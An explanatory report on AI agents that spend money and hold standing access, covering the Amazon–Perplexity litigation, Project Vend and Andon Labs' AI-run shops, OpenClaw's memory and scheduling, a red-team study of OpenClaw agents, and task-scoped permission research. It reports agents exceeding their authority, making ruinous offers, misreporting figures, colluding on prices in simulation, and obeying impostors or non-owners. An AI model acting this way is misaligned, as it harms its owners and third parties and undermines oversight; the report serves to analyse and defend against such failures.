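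After a customer logs in, a shop's website normally stores a cookie in her browser, a small piece of data that keeps her logged in. An agent in the same browser can then open her order history, use her saved addresses and pay with her stored card. The shop hasn't issued the agent a token with a scope. The agent's requests come through the customer's session, so the shop may not be able to tell which clicks were hers.

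Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes how this works in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks Comet's assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's own computer exchanges data with Amazon.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using the assistant on Amazon. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. On that view, a customer's permission to use her account wasn't enough. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping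 tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of entering the accounts covertly and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court found the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that a broader reading of the law could expose individual users to criminal liability. They limited the decision to the facts before them. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

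The ruling helped Perplexity by treating the assistant's access as the user's own. Similar reasoning could work against users in a dispute over a bad purchase, since a bank might argue that the order was also the user's own. But the court was interpreting laws on computer access, and payment disputes fall under different rules.

Amazon then turned to its contract with customers and to technical measures. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the notice that Muse's users saw: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent could use passwords and payment methods from secure storage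 without seeing them. Amazon compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app usually places orders through its own service, while these agents use the customer's existing account.

The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and accused it of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, on 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The reasoning that protected Perplexity in August might not apply if the mobile assistant reaches Amazon through Perplexity's own servers.

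The August ruling limits Amazon's use of hacking law against Perplexity, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. Amazon can still block agents it detects, and its notice to Muse's users relied on conditions they had accepted. If the runner's shoes were available only on Amazon, Amazon could refuse the order even if she had a valid mandate for $120 proving that she wanted them.

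## Project Vend: an agent with an operating budget

A payment mandate lists what an agent may buy, while an operating budget gives the agent a sum of money and a goal and lets it choose the purchases. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave a Claude model such a budget to run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop and a café on the same principle.

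### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Under its instructions, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions have a placeholder instead of the opening balance.

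| Task | What the agent could do alone | What needed people |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Choose products and look for suppliers online | Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, which the agent didn't know |
| Prices | Change them on the checkout system | Nothing |
| Customers | Talk to them on Slack, take requests, offer discounts | Nothing |
| Physical work | Ask for it by email | Andon Labs staff restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee |

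The shop lost money, though Anthropic's text doesn't give a total. The steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. It also handed out discount codes to people who argued for them, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

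A spending cap would have done little to prevent most of these problems. Buying a cube at the market price is an ordinary purchase, and the agent loses money only when it later sells the cube for too little. For a while, the agent also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that didn't exist, which a cap wouldn't have prevented because it limits only outgoing money.

### Procedures and a supervising agent

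For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent could now see what each item had cost and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

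Anthropic counts requiring the agent to follow procedures among the changes that helped most. Before answering a request for a new product, the agent had to look up the price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

It is harder to credit the supervising agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, with helping the shop. It set sales targets and announced that every financial decision needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the supervisor tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved nearly 90% of requests for lenient treatment of customers, refusing more than a hundred. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message it reported $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and understated the remaining gap by $63.55.

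Anthropic suggests the shop may have become profitable despite its CEO agent, and points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model. A second agent adds little control if the same arguments persuade both. It is uncertain how much each of the other changes contributed, because the model, tools and instructions changed over the same months.

### Promises larger than the balance

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and related companies. Together the machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit.

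In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked to buy this deal a thousand times, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When someone asked whether this was sustainable, the agent calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40 and an account balance of about $1,001.

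The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. The customers were office workers playing a game, so nobody insisted on delivery. A business with real customers could have faced complaints, refund claims and perhaps lawsuits over promises worth nearly 500 times its balance.

Other incidents show further kinds of commitment that a budget misses:

- *Open-ended contracts.* An Anthropic engineer proposed that the shop lock in a price for onions to be bought in January. The two agents agreed to 400 pounds at $0.65, a baseline of $260, and to pay the difference if the market price rose. Signing would have cost nothing, and the possible loss had no upper limit. A colleague then told them that a US law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures.
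- *Employment.* After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered a staff member work as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.
- *Sales to impostors.* People copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs didn't order the computers, because a person had to complete every purchase.

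That last check protected the money, but the agent had already made the offer. Controlling the offers would take separate rules in ordinary software that, for example, reject any price below cost at checkout, cap outstanding store credit, and require a human signature on contracts.

### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was told to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. blooloop, drawing on Andon Labs' blog post, reports that Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and interviewed and selected the staff.

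Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes the bot, Luna, as having a debit card on an account holding $100,000. A debit card would normally stop working once that money was gone. If Luna instead had a credit card with a higher limit, the budget was only an instruction, and somebody had to monitor the spending to enforce it.

Andon Labs' founders, rather than the agent, made the largest commitment, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, which was nearly three times the budget. They also helped with permits. The staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its own attendance policy, which it had lost track of. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried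 it out, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

Within these limits, Luna mostly decides for itself when to involve anyone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, describes making dozens of decisions a day without human input. The agent goes to "the Board" when a tool is broken, it lacks a capability or it is unsure about strategy, but none of these triggers is a spending threshold.

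Some of the harm didn't involve purchases. Entrepreneur reports that Luna posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. Luna also approved every request for time off, including late ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

Published accounts of the shop's finances conflict. Entrepreneur reported that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German report from September, put the amount left after five months at a little over $60,000, with revenue of about $20,000. Both retell other outlets' reporting, and one may have confused the amount lost with the amount remaining. The shop was losing money in both accounts. Soon after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

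Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows more clearly how little a budget can constrain an agent's spending. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and began with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. The agent had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model could process at once, which caused the agent to forget earlier orders.

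A later account, ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, puts spending under Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $38,000 and revenue at $9,000. The original budget and all the revenue total only $30,000, so if the figures count the same things, Andon Labs must have added about $8,000. The company was willing to accept losses for the sake of the research, but a budget doesn't cap spending if the owner keeps adding money.

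Andon Labs then moved the café to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut the orders. The new model took over decisions for the same business, with the same accounts. An operator who replaces a model usually gives the new one all of the old one's standing access, whether or not anyone has tested the new model with it.

### Budgets for computing and model use

These businesses also had model costs that didn't depend on what they bought. Companies such as Anthropic and Google charge for models by the token, a short piece of text, and a long-running agent processes large amounts of text at every step. etailment puts the cost of Luna's model at about $20,000 over five months, roughly equal to the shop's revenue. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model costs at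 least as much as the café takes in. In Project Vend, Claudius and its CEO sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which used tokens even though they bought nothing.

An operator can limit such costs with an alert or a hard cap. An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a threshold but leaves the service running, while a hard cap makes the provider refuse further requests. The word "budget" can mean either, and people easily mistake an alert for a cap. In 2025, a Google Cloud budget sent notifications by default and didn't stop spending by itself.

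Alerts also depend on billing data, which arrives late. AWS updated the data behind its budget tool at least once a day in 2025, so hours could pass before a sudden rise appeared. If an agent starts servers that cost $40 an hour and the data is twelve hours behind, the agent will have spent $480 beyond the threshold before the alert goes out, and it will spend more if no one sees the alert until morning. A company can have the alert trigger a program that withdraws permissions or shuts the servers down, but that program relies on the same delayed data.

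A model provider can act faster because it counts the tokens in each request. Prepaid credit is a fairly firm cap unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups.

The level a limit applies to also matters. A limit on one API key stops one agent, provided the agent can't find or create another key. A limit on a project covers every key in it. A limit on the whole organisation is the surest way to cap the bill, but a single runaway agent could use it all up and cut off everyone else. Where the provider offers limits at several levels, companies can combine them so that the lower ones normally take effect first.

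### Fifty dollars an action

An invented example shows how much a modest-looking cap permits. Suppose an operator lets an agent spend at most $50 on any one action and $200 a day. In 30 days the agent can spend

$200 × 30 = $6,000.

The per-action limit doesn't reduce this $6,000 total, because four $50 purchases reach the daily limit. It blocks a $600 laptop but allows twelve $50 gift cards over three days. The daily limit resets every morning, so the total reaches $73,000 in a year unless the operator also sets an overall limit or an end date.

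Now suppose the agent can start sub-agents, as in Andon Labs' businesses, where a lead agent has others for procurement, customer communications and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). What ten of them can spend depends on whether each has its own cap:

| | One agent | Ten sub-agents, separate caps | Ten sub-agents, one shared cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Per day | $200 | $2,000 | $200 |
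| In 30 days | $6,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |

With separate caps, the agents can spend at most the daily cap times the number of agents times the number of days. If the lead agent can start any number of sub-agents, it effectively sets its own budget. A shared cap avoids this, but some program has to keep one running total and check it before every payment. If each sub-agent reads the total itself and then spends, two of them can both read that $50 is left and both spend it.

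### What small trials can show

These trials are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Each involved one business or a handful of machines, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The office customers knew it was an experiment, and many tried to trick the agent, which probably led to more absurd bargains than ordinary shoppers would have gotten. But they mostly wanted a joke and a free snack. Serious fraudsters would have tried for more, and the operators were close by to cancel bad deals.

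Anthropic also lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters soon got nearly all the stock for free, along with a PlayStation 5 that the agent had bought for "marketing purposes". The newspaper's headline, as quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, gives the loss as hundreds of dollars. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated summary that covers offices as well as newsrooms, gives a loss of more than $1,000.

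The office trials also used models from 2025. Much of the evidence on newer models comes from simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a vending business for a simulated year, with complications such as adversarial suppliers, and averages its score over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a test reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

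The models had also emailed one another to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Between real competitors, an agreement like that could break competition law, and neither side would have to spend anything to make it. An agent's balance may therefore rise without showing a new liability. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models earned more in the company's tests, according to etailment. Luna lost money partly by being generous, and an operator who corrects that by pressing an agent for profit has more reason to check what the agent agrees to.

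## OpenClaw: persistent memory and an agent that is always on

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets private individuals run an always-on agent on their own computers. It connects a language model to the owner's chat accounts, files and shell. Andon Labs' shop agents also worked around the clock, but the company's staff were there to step in. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025 and describes "explosive growth" since then. Typical uses include compiling research, drafting emails, coordinating schedules and answering customers' questions.

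OpenClaw can start work without a new request, and it keeps notes that it reads in later sessions. Together, these features affect how much of its existing access it uses when nobody is watching.

### Where it runs and what wakes it

OpenClaw's main program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. OpenClaw lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Signal, iMessage and Slack among the services it connects to. The owner can message the agent as she would a colleague, and the agent can read and write in her chats. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a personal machine the agent can by default use all the local files, credentials and services.

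The Gateway contains a scheduler that sends the model a stored prompt at a set time, and the model then begins a turn with its usual tools. OpenClaw keeps these scheduled jobs in a database so they survive a restart. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the initial setup creates one job, a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes.

The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* tell the agent to check for urgent email, upcoming events and mentions on social media. It should contact its owner if something important arrives, or if it hasn't sent her anything for more than eight hours. It doesn't need to ask before reorganising its memory files, updating documentation or pushing its own changes to a code repository.

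Deleting the regular check doesn't stop all unprompted activity, because the agent also runs at other times, such as when a background command finishes. A long-lived token like Drift's only keeps access available, whereas a scheduled agent keeps using its access.

### Instructions and memory in plain files

The model retains nothing between sessions. Everything the agent appears to remember is text that OpenClaw puts into the model's prompt or that the agent looks up, and most of it comes from files in one folder.

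| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Operating instructions | Every session |
| `SOUL.md` | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| `USER.md` | The owner's preferences, written as directives | At the start of a session |
| `MEMORY.md` | Lasting facts and decisions | At the start of a direct chat with the owner |
| Dated notes | Each day's events and observations | The last two days' notes at the start of a new session; older ones through a search |

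The owner can open any of these files in a text editor. The agent can edit them too, and the template includes an instruction to update `AGENTS.md` when the agent learns a lesson. The agent can therefore rewrite its own instructions, whereas Claude Code protects its settings files from such changes.

OpenClaw can make notes permanent without waiting for the owner's approval. Before it condenses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a background process called "dreaming", on by default, which later moves selected notes into `MEMORY.md`. The process favours notes that the agent has retrieved often and for varied queries. The owner can read a diary of the changes.

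### From one invoice to all invoices

Suppose a freelance translator has connected OpenClaw to her mailbox. The agent drafts an €800 invoice to a publisher she has worked with for years. She checks the amount and writes, "You may send this invoice." The agent sends it and saves the note "The user lets me send invoices."

| Part of the grant | Her message on Tuesday | The saved note |
|---|---|---|
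| Holder | The agent in this conversation | Any agent that reads the file |
| Resource | One invoice, to one publisher | Any invoice, to anyone |
| Operation | Send it once | Send |
| Condition | She had checked the amount | None |
| Expiry | When the agent sent it | None |

Three weeks later, a scheduled check finds an invoice to a new client in her drafts folder. She had typed an extra zero, making it €8,000, and had left it to check in the morning. The default instructions let the agent send emails its user has requested, but tell it to ask before any other outbound action. Under those instructions alone, the agent should ask before sending this invoice, but the note means it can treat the invoice as already requested and send it during the night.

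Since the first day, the mailbox connection has allowed the agent to send any email, so the agent's effective authority hasn't grown. The note's only effect is that the agent no longer asks a question, but that question was the translator's only protection against her own typing error.

OpenClaw's format for preferences makes this mistake easier to make. The agent is supposed to write them in `USER.md` as current directives, such as "Always" or "Never", without dates. This keeps the file short and free of contradictions. But in a later session, neither the agent nor the owner can tell from an undated directive whether it began as a considered instruction or a passing remark.

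OpenClaw's advice is better for what it calls "action-sensitive memories", which should include the condition under which the agent may act, when the permission expires and who gave it. A careful note would read, "On Tuesday the user approved this one invoice after checking it. Ask about others." To write such a note, the model has to classify the approval as a permission and not just a fact about its user.

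Dreaming probably wouldn't correct the careless version. The agent retrieves the note whenever it deals with billing, which makes the note a good candidate for long-term storage. Dreaming excludes material from untrusted sources, but this note is the agent's summary of a conversation with its owner.

### Preferences, passwords and other people's instructions

An agent can similarly come to treat a preference as a permission. The note "Doesn't like interruptions during the day" is useful for timing messages, but an agent might also take it as a reason to skip a confirmation.

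A saved credential, by contrast, does add access. Suppose the translator gives the agent a password to upload one file to a client's portal. Under the default instructions, the agent should leave secrets out of its memory unless she asks it to keep them. If it saves the password anyway, every later session that can read the memory file can use the portal. OpenClaw recommends backing up the folder containing that file as a git repository, ideally a private one. If she deletes the password from the file after a backup, it remains in the repository's history.

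The agent may also save an instruction from someone other than its owner. For example, a client's email might ask it to send all future invoices to a different address. If the agent records this as a fact about billing, the note won't show that a client asked for it. OpenClaw now tracks the origin of its memory files and does not automatically load files it has recorded as untrusted into context. This helps with text from strangers, but it helps less when the owner asks the agent to summarise a client's email and the agent misreports who wanted what.

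Some memories only inform the agent's work, such as the publisher's postal address. Others, such as "The user lets me send invoices", change what the agent will do without asking first. One way to tell them apart is to imagine deleting the note. If the agent would then ask before acting, the note has been working as a permission. Both kinds are ordinary text in the same files, so an owner has to read them to tell which is which. Notes that only inform can also do harm, since an incorrect bank account number could send a client's payment to the wrong person.

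An agent's memory is better suited to loosening limits than to setting them. OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs owners to approval settings and sandboxing for firm limits. A saved instruction such as "never send an invoice above €5,000" would be no firmer than Lemkin's code freeze. But where the only check is the agent's habit of asking first, a sentence in a memory file is enough to remove that check. Claude Code's saved allow-rules also let the agent act without asking, but ordinary code applies them, and only to commands that match.

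### Standing orders

Owners can also give the agent continuing permission on purpose. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how to write programs of work, usually in `AGENTS.md`, that give the agent "permanent operating authority". Each program specifies its scope, the events that trigger it, the actions that need approval, and when the agent should stop and ask, but the guide doesn't list an expiry date among these elements.

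In one example, the agent drafts and schedules social media posts. The owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has standing approval. Its permission widens because a month has passed, even if the owner stopped reading the posts after the first week. OpenClaw also advises owners to start with narrow authority and expand it "as trust builds", which would mean basing the decision on the agent's record rather than on elapsed time.

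A standing order is still much better than the invoice note, because the owner wrote it, knows it exists and can reread it. But its limits are instructions to a model, in a file the agent can edit.

### Memory controls in ChatGPT, Claude and OpenClaw

ChatGPT and Claude keep their memory on the companies' servers, and users manage it through settings instead of files. The details below about these two products come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions in late 2025.

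| | ChatGPT | Claude | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | A list of saved memories, but no full list of what it draws from past chats | A summary of what it has kept from past chats | All the files |
| Edit | By telling ChatGPT what to change | In the summary, or by telling Claude | Directly in the files |
| Limit to a project | An option when creating the project | Automatic; each project has its own memory | No project setting, but the owner can set up a separate agent |
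| Delete | One memory or all of them; deleting a chat leaves memories saved from it | By editing the summary or resetting memory | By deleting lines or files, though backups may keep copies |

Project limits would help the translator if she kept each client's work in a separate project. Permission to send the publisher's invoice would then apply only within the publisher's project, although the agent could still treat it as permission to send the publisher's next invoice.

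Memory can also move between products. OpenClaw can import notes from the agents Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. It leaves out credentials and settings, and stores the imported notes separately, where the agent can search them but doesn't load them automatically. Even so, an approval that a developer gave to one agent can appear in another agent's search results. The original agent may have had a sandbox or a permission prompt that the new one lacks.

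### Agents of Chaos

The translator's agent mostly hears from its owner, but Shapira and colleagues studied what OpenClaw agents do when other people contact them. In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. Four of the six named agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had memory files, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell without restrictions on its tools. The agents ran on separate virtual machines rather than on their owners' personal computers.

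The agents did a lot for people who weren't their owners:

- *Files and commands.* Two agents ran shell commands, listed directories and transferred files for almost anyone, as long as the request didn't look obviously harmful.
- *Private email.* One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but later disclosed whole emails that contained it. (The researchers had planted the number.)
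- *The owner's tools.* To protect a secret for a non-owner, an agent reset its local email setup and lost access to its owner's mail service. The message with the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.
- *Work without an end.* At a non-owner's request, two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly a short novel's worth of text, but one of them also set up a scheduled job with no end date.

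In another case, a non-owner gained lasting influence over an agent through its memory file, which contained a link to a set of rules that he could still edit. After he changed them, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the Discord server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Because the file linked to the rules, he could change them after the agent had accepted them, much as an MCP server's tools can change after the user has consented.

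An agent's caution in one channel didn't always carry over to another. In one Discord channel, an agent recognised that someone was impersonating its owner and refused to obey. In a new private channel, the agent had the same powers but no record of the impersonation. It accepted the same impostor as its owner and let that person delete its memory and instruction files and reassign administrative access.

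The agents refused other requests, such as forging an email's sender, altering stored messages and spreading hidden instructions to other agents. In one exchange, an agent that had refused a person's request to move a file learned that a second agent had complied. It warned the second agent, which agreed to stop accepting such requests from that person. Sharing information can therefore restrict what agents do as well as expand it.

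Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, but didn't measure how often they do. They also didn't record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents had wider permissions than a careful owner would give them, and newer models may respond differently.

The study is weaker evidence about memory and scheduling. The researchers didn't run the same agents without memory, so they couldn't separate its effect from the effects of shell access or of a model too willing to help strangers. Scheduled jobs often failed to run because of software faults, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. A controlled test of the invoice problem would give the same agent the same draft, with and without a saved approval, and measure how often the agent sent it without asking.

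### What OpenClaw changed during 2026

Shapira and colleagues describe OpenClaw's settings as of February 2026, which can be compared with its documentation from late November and early December. The settings did not all change in the same direction.

In February, a special "heartbeat" woke the agent every 30 minutes by default. OpenClaw has since turned it into an ordinary scheduled job with the same default interval. The owner can now edit or delete it like any other job, and restarts and upgrades don't restore it once it's deleted. Setup creates the job for only one agent, so other agents have no regular check until somebody adds one.

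Before the conversion, OpenClaw skipped a heartbeat if it had no route for delivering a message. OpenClaw now runs the converted job anyway, so an agent can work through its checklist, with all its usual tools, even when it has no way of telling its owner what it did.

Tracking untrusted memory is a clearer improvement, since the February description doesn't mention any such check. At that time, `USER.md` held the owner's name, time zone and personal notes, and preferences went into `MEMORY.md`. `USER.md` now holds preferences written as commands, which probably makes the agent more consistent but also gives a badly worded note more force.

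Other permissions have hardly changed. The agent could edit its own operating instructions in February, and the current template still encourages it to. The list of work the agent can do without asking is nearly the same as in OpenClaw's earlier template, but now includes reviewing and updating `USER.md`.

### The case for broad access

OpenClaw's maintainers argue that an owner who has to prompt every task will forget routine work and become the bottleneck. *OpenClaw Standing Orders*, a page on a personal notes site, makes a similar case from a user's side. It says an agent without standing authority can only respond to messages, while an owner who grants that authority can say "while I sleep, do this" and wake up to supervised code, sorted messages and a briefing. The page adds that written orders make this work auditable and safe to deploy. They do make it easier to audit, because the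 owner can compare the agent's actions with them, but safety depends more on what the agent can access if it misreads them.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* says that agents like OpenClaw have improved mostly because they have wider access, chiefly to credentials, transaction data and the local computer. It compares OpenClaw to a trustee, who has continuing authority and discretion but owes loyalty to a beneficiary. OpenClaw resembles a trustee more in its authority than in its loyalty, since the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study often acted for whoever was asking.

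An agent can provide much of the benefit without the broadest access. A morning briefing needs permission to read mail and a calendar, but not to send or delete anything. Shapira and colleagues point out that an owner who runs OpenClaw on a separate machine can connect only selected services, such as a calendar with read-only access. The translator could let her agent prepare invoices overnight through a connection that can't send email, then send them herself in the morning. This would take her a few minutes a day and give her another chance to notice the extra zero.

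## Task-scoped permissions: granting access one job at a time

The translator's agent could send an invoice at night because its mailbox connection stayed active between jobs. Under a task-scoped system, software works out what access each job needs, issues credentials for only that access and withdraws them when the job ends. This is just-in-time access in which software, not a person, usually decides what to issue. Researchers proposed several such designs in 2026, and a few also published measurements.

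### From a task to its credentials

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design for companies whose agents hold every credential that an employee's role might ever need. Suppose someone in the finance department tells an agent, "Email our auditor last month's payment totals." The system would handle the request in four steps:

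1. *Role ceiling.* Each department has a fixed list of permissions. The agent can't receive anything outside the finance list, whatever the task.
2. *Task classifier.* A small language model takes the text of the request and gives each of 15 permissions a confidence score. Riskier permissions need a higher score. Here the classifier should select reading the database and sending external email.
3. *Prohibitions.* Fixed rules remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs. One rule covers reading the database together with sending external email, but it exempts finance and three other departments whose work requires both.
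4. *Credentials.* A credential service issues credentials for the permissions that remain. Noyan envisages starting a fresh agent for each task and shutting it down afterwards.

This agent would have no credential for the employee's mailbox, so an instruction hidden in a database record couldn't make it read her mail. The instruction could still make it send the totals to a stranger, because the permission to send external email covers every outside address.

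### Access removed and access wrongly withheld

For the experiment, a language model generated 600 requests for an invented company with six departments and labelled each request with the fewest permissions it required. An independent expert's labels agreed with these almost completely. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The experiment compared lists of permissions and didn't run an agent on the tasks.

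Each permission counts for 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on its risk. The fifteen permissions total 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points, the baseline for the results.

| What limits the agent | Weighted access removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

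The 84.4% counts every permission the system removed, whether or not the task needed it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The excess that remains is a better measure. On average the agent kept 4.85 of the 31 points, and only about 0.53 of those exceeded what the task required.

Using all fifteen permissions as the baseline also overstates the classifier's benefit, since many companies already limit access by role. The classifier removed 78% of the access that the role ceiling allowed.

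The system's main weakness is that it withholds access that tasks need. It did so in 23 of the 100 test tasks, and with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that the system should be put to real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and at least 90% of the permissions granted were needed. None of the settings met both conditions.

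Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, left 14% of tasks without a permission they needed, compared with 21% for the small classifier, but it granted about 70% more excess access. It used the same cut-offs and had six worked examples in its instructions. Noyan trained the small classifier in about fourteen minutes on a single graphics processor, so a company could run it on its own machines and retrain it when company policy changes.

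The prohibitions removed nothing further, because the classifier never selected a forbidden pair. When Noyan tested them without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it, they cut three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' ordinary tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair, but were blocked because the department's list contained both. Checking for pairs while the agent works should avoid most of these failures, but Noyan hasn't tested that version.

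### Why an agent can have limits that staff couldn't

Least privilege requires access to fit the task, but companies settled for granting it by role because somebody would otherwise have had to change each employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, which software can process in a fraction of a second, so Noyan concludes that an agent is easier to govern than an employee in this one respect. The classifier doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, because it assesses the user's request rather than the agent's behaviour.

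This is convincing for routine requests that make clear what they need, but many requests don't. The office manager who asked an agent to tidy the calendar said nothing about outside guests or private calendars. The expert agreed closely with the labels, which suggests that the test requests were unusually clear. Two experts might list quite different permissions for "sort out the Henderson account". The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs. Noyan suggests testing it on a department that wasn't in its training data.

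Some access needs become clear only after the work has begun, as with the assistant that had to choose how to process company records. A classifier run only once, at the start, can't account for them, so the agent has to request more access, much as an MCP client does through step-up authorization.

Ending access on time is also difficult. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. A queued message can still go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. The credential service therefore has to check that every part of a task has finished, rather than rely only on the main agent's report.

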